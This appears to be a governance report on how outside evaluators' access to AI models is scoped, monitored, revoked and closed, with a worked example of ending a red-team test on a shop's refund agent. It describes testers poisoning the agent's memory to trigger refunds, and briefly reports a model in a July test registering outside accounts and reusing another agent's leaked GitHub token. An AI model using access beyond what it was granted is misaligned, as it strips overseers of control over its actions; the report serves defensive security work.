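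A revocation clause needs limits, because a developer that can cancel an evaluator's login for any reason can also end an investigation that is about to embarrass it. The contract could let the developer suspend a login at once if it suspects theft, but require it to restore access or give written reasons within a day. Evaluators should then be free to say publicly that they lost access, even if the reasons are confidential.

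In their auditing paper, Brundage and colleagues are concerned with the expiry of audit findings rather than credentials. AI systems change so often that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. To detect these changes, they recommend continuous automated monitoring between audits, for example of how a model behaves through its API.

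Year-round monitoring is hard to reconcile with short-lived access, because the monitor needs a credential that works all year or one that it can keep renewing. The auditor could separate monitoring from access to the model's internals. A monitoring account might send the same 200 questions every night, using a one-hour token that permits nothing else, while access to the internals would open only for each audit. A thief who took over the monitor could keep renewing its token, but would get little more than answers to ordinary questions.

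Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, in which deeper access supports firmer conclusions. They consider the first level the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI, with the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two aren't yet feasible. By their account, then, the best audits today still rely heavily on what the company tells the auditor.

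These documents agree partly because the same people worked on them. Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and George Balston all helped write AEF-1 and the auditing paper, and contributed to the consultation by Hurel and colleagues. When the auditing paper appeared, they worked for Transluce, METR and the auditing institute AVERI. They know the practical problems firsthand, but they are a small group with an interest in better access, so the three documents are not independent findings.

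### What the White House accord adds

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes it as a voluntary, single-page agreement. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that it includes audits by an external firm and reviews by each company's board, and that President Trump called the standards "morally binding".

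On December 3, the White House announced dates for commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, CNA reports. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

These milestones set when a company must hire its auditor, but not what the auditor may examine, how long access lasts or who can withdraw it. A one-page accord also has little room for these terms, so each company's contract will probably set them. The announcement left only 19 working days to negotiate, excluding Christmas Day, which is one fewer than the EU Code suggests for a single evaluation. The auditors will also arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have no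 agreed standard to audit against.

The auditor's task is to "monitor model safety", which sounds more like an ongoing job than a four-week visit. If so, the companies will almost immediately face the conflict between continuous monitoring and brief access.

In August, after incidents during tests by AISI and Irregular, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It also planned to review what it expects from testers on isolation, credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. These topics would make a good outline for an auditor's contract. The planned review also suggests that OpenAI, one of the most experienced buyers of outside testing, didn't consider its own arrangements adequate at the time.

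### What organisations do in practice

The NHIMG survey figure and the one Hackrate's founders cited don't show how organisations normally let outsiders test AI. The first concerns opinions of short-lived credentials, and the second concerns trust in penetration testers' reports.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) is closer to the subject. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, sent a questionnaire to AI companies. OpenAI replied that outside assessors had tested early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. This is useful, but it is one company's account of its own practice. The 39 experts whom Hurel and colleagues consulted identified risks and remedies but did not count how many organisations use each remedy.

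Documents published by individual organisations are more specific. The requirements in the table below bind only companies that sign the Code or evaluations that follow AEF-1.

| | EU Code and AEF-1 (requirements) | AWS (recommendations) | HackerOne (product features) | METR (reported practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Code: adequate access, with each person and program authorised. AEF-1: enough technical access for the question under test | A list, before each test, of what is in scope and what is excluded | A list of addresses that researchers can reach | Only researchers on an evaluation can use the model or read its answers |
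| Expiry | Code: authorisations rechecked at least every six months | New credentials after each round of testing | An administrator pauses access by hand | Shorter-lived credentials since the March theft |
| Monitoring | Code: a security team responds to alerts, but needs permission to store test messages | Logs in the customer's account, reviewed after each test | Traffic logs and an activity page | Automatic alerts, escalated if unresolved after 12 hours |
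| Revocation | Code: no procedure in the appendices | Replacing a credential ends the old one | Pause one researcher, several or the whole programme | Routine removal of access, with periodic reviews to catch mistakes |
| Proof of closure | Code: none in the appendices | Check the credential logs for unauthorised use | An audit log of changes to access | Periodic access reviews |

The technical limit on scope can differ from the written one, even though the entries on scope look the firmest. HackerOne lets a customer add "supporting routes", which are addresses that researchers can reach through the gateway although they aren't part of the agreed test. A login server could be one, since testers may need to pass through it without being allowed to attack it. The shop would have to list such addresses in the rules of engagement, because the gateway won't stop a tester who attacks one.

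METR's 12-hour limit for escalating an alert is reasonable but can still be expensive. At the March thief's average rate, waiting 12 hours would have cost about $14,300. That is far better than three weeks, but it would be much too slow for a key to a model without safeguards.

The proof-of-closure row is the weakest. AWS asks for a check for unauthorised use, and HackerOne can show that an administrator acted to close access, but none of the entries includes a test of whether the old credential still works.

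### How the answer changes with the stakes

The Code calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. Hurel and colleagues similarly rate leftover access as a medium risk if the outsider could only query the model and a high risk if the outsider could modify it. They don't rate leftover permission to read a model's internals, which is odd, because a forgotten account that can still read the parameters might let a thief copy the whole model.

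For any credential, an organisation can ask what a thief could do with it before someone noticed. Suppose the shop also has a public chatbot that answers delivery questions from pages on its website. Anyone can already attack it, so a tester's account adds little risk. Separate keys with an end date and a combined spending cap of £20 a day would limit the loss over ten working days (12 calendar days) to £240. A dedicated gateway would probably cost more than it saved, unless the chatbot could also open customers' orders.

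The support agent can move money, so it needs the £1 refund limit, the daily cap, hourly tokens and separate logins. If a thief who can renew the tokens goes unnoticed from 5 p.m. on the middle Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday, the shop could lose £400 with the cap, or £4,224 without it. If the shop can absorb a £400 loss, it doesn't need a night shift to watch the test, though it might without the cap.

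Even an hour of stolen access may be too long when a model is unreleased and its safeguards are off, so the controls have to prevent unauthorized access in the first place. The Code calls for multi-factor login, a small number of people with direct access, a security review of the interface, and background checks on contractors who could read or change the parameters. An evaluator could also work only on laptops that the developer manages, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI.

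The Code also lists limits on a model's output as a defence against theft of the parameters, but elsewhere it calls for developers to adapt rate limits so that tests bring out a model's full abilities. These aims conflict less than they seem to. An evaluator who collected 30,000 answers a day at 2,000 characters each would need about 60 megabytes of output. Under a daily limit of that size, a thief would need about 46 years to smuggle out one terabyte of parameters. The same limit would do little against distillation, which needs only the answers, and nothing against someone who wants help with a single cyberattack.

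Evaluators with this kind of access also have to report a theft quickly. If the model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code gives its developer five days from learning of the involvement to send a first report to the EU's AI Office. An evaluator who takes days to report a stolen laptop could delay the developer's investigation by that long. Hurel and colleagues recommend that the parties agree on a fixed number of hours for reporting a dangerous capability. A similar deadline would suit stolen credentials.

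### Closing the support agent's test

Suppose the engagement ends at 5 p.m. on the second Friday. The shop has three sign-in accounts (one for each tester and one for the automated tool), three virtual keys and ten test customer accounts to close. An engineer lists these 16 items and records when each one stopped working.

The engineer first pauses the automated tool at the gateway, because it can start about six new conversations a minute, and lets the agent finish the conversations already in progress. The engineer then disables the three sign-in accounts, so that nobody can get a new token, followed by any refresh tokens, the virtual keys and the test customers. The pause alone isn't enough, because anyone with the right permission can undo it.

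The engineer then tries the old credentials. If the gateway is still blocking tester A, a failed login may show only that the gateway works, so the engineer should repeat the attempt from a machine that can reach the login server directly. The attempt should fail with an authentication error, since a timeout might come from a temporary fault. The engineer should also try a saved access token and, if it is self-contained and still works, try it again after its expiry time.

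Copies of keys may remain in the vault, the automated tool's settings, the logs and the draft report, so the shop and the security firm each search their own systems. If a tester saw a provider key, the shop also has to replace that key through the model company.

Cleaning the agent's memory takes more care. The engineer could erase everything on an isolated copy, but restoring the live agent from a pre-test backup would also delete two weeks of real customers' notes. The engineer can instead remove only the notes saved during test conversations, then use a new customer account to mention code 77 and ask for a refund. One refusal proves little, so the engineer makes the request 59 times, as the testers did with their attacks.

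The test may also have left things that aren't on the shop's list, such as refunds waiting at the payment company or accounts that the automated tool opened elsewhere. OpenAI reports that in AISI's July test, its GPT-5.6 Sol model registered accounts with outside network services and reused a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public view. AISI hadn't issued those credentials, so a list of issued credentials wouldn't have included them. The engineer has to look for such leftovers in the tool's transcripts and the record of outgoing connections.

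The last concern is the data the security firm holds. Hurel and colleagues recommend a contract clause that requires testers to destroy it. The firm should state where it kept transcripts, including backups and any AI service it used to analyse them, and confirm in writing when it has deleted them. The shop can't verify these statements, so it should avoid giving the firm real customer data.

However, the contract shouldn't order the firm to delete everything that Friday. The 90-day limit on the shop's own full logs would suit the firm's transcripts too. A company that has signed the EU Code must keep its records of a serious incident for at least five years, so if the test turns up signs of one, both sides should suspend deletion until they know what happened.

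The shop leaves an alert on all 16 items. If one triggers the alert in November, the cause may be a script the security firm forgot to switch off, and the manager can find out with a phone call.
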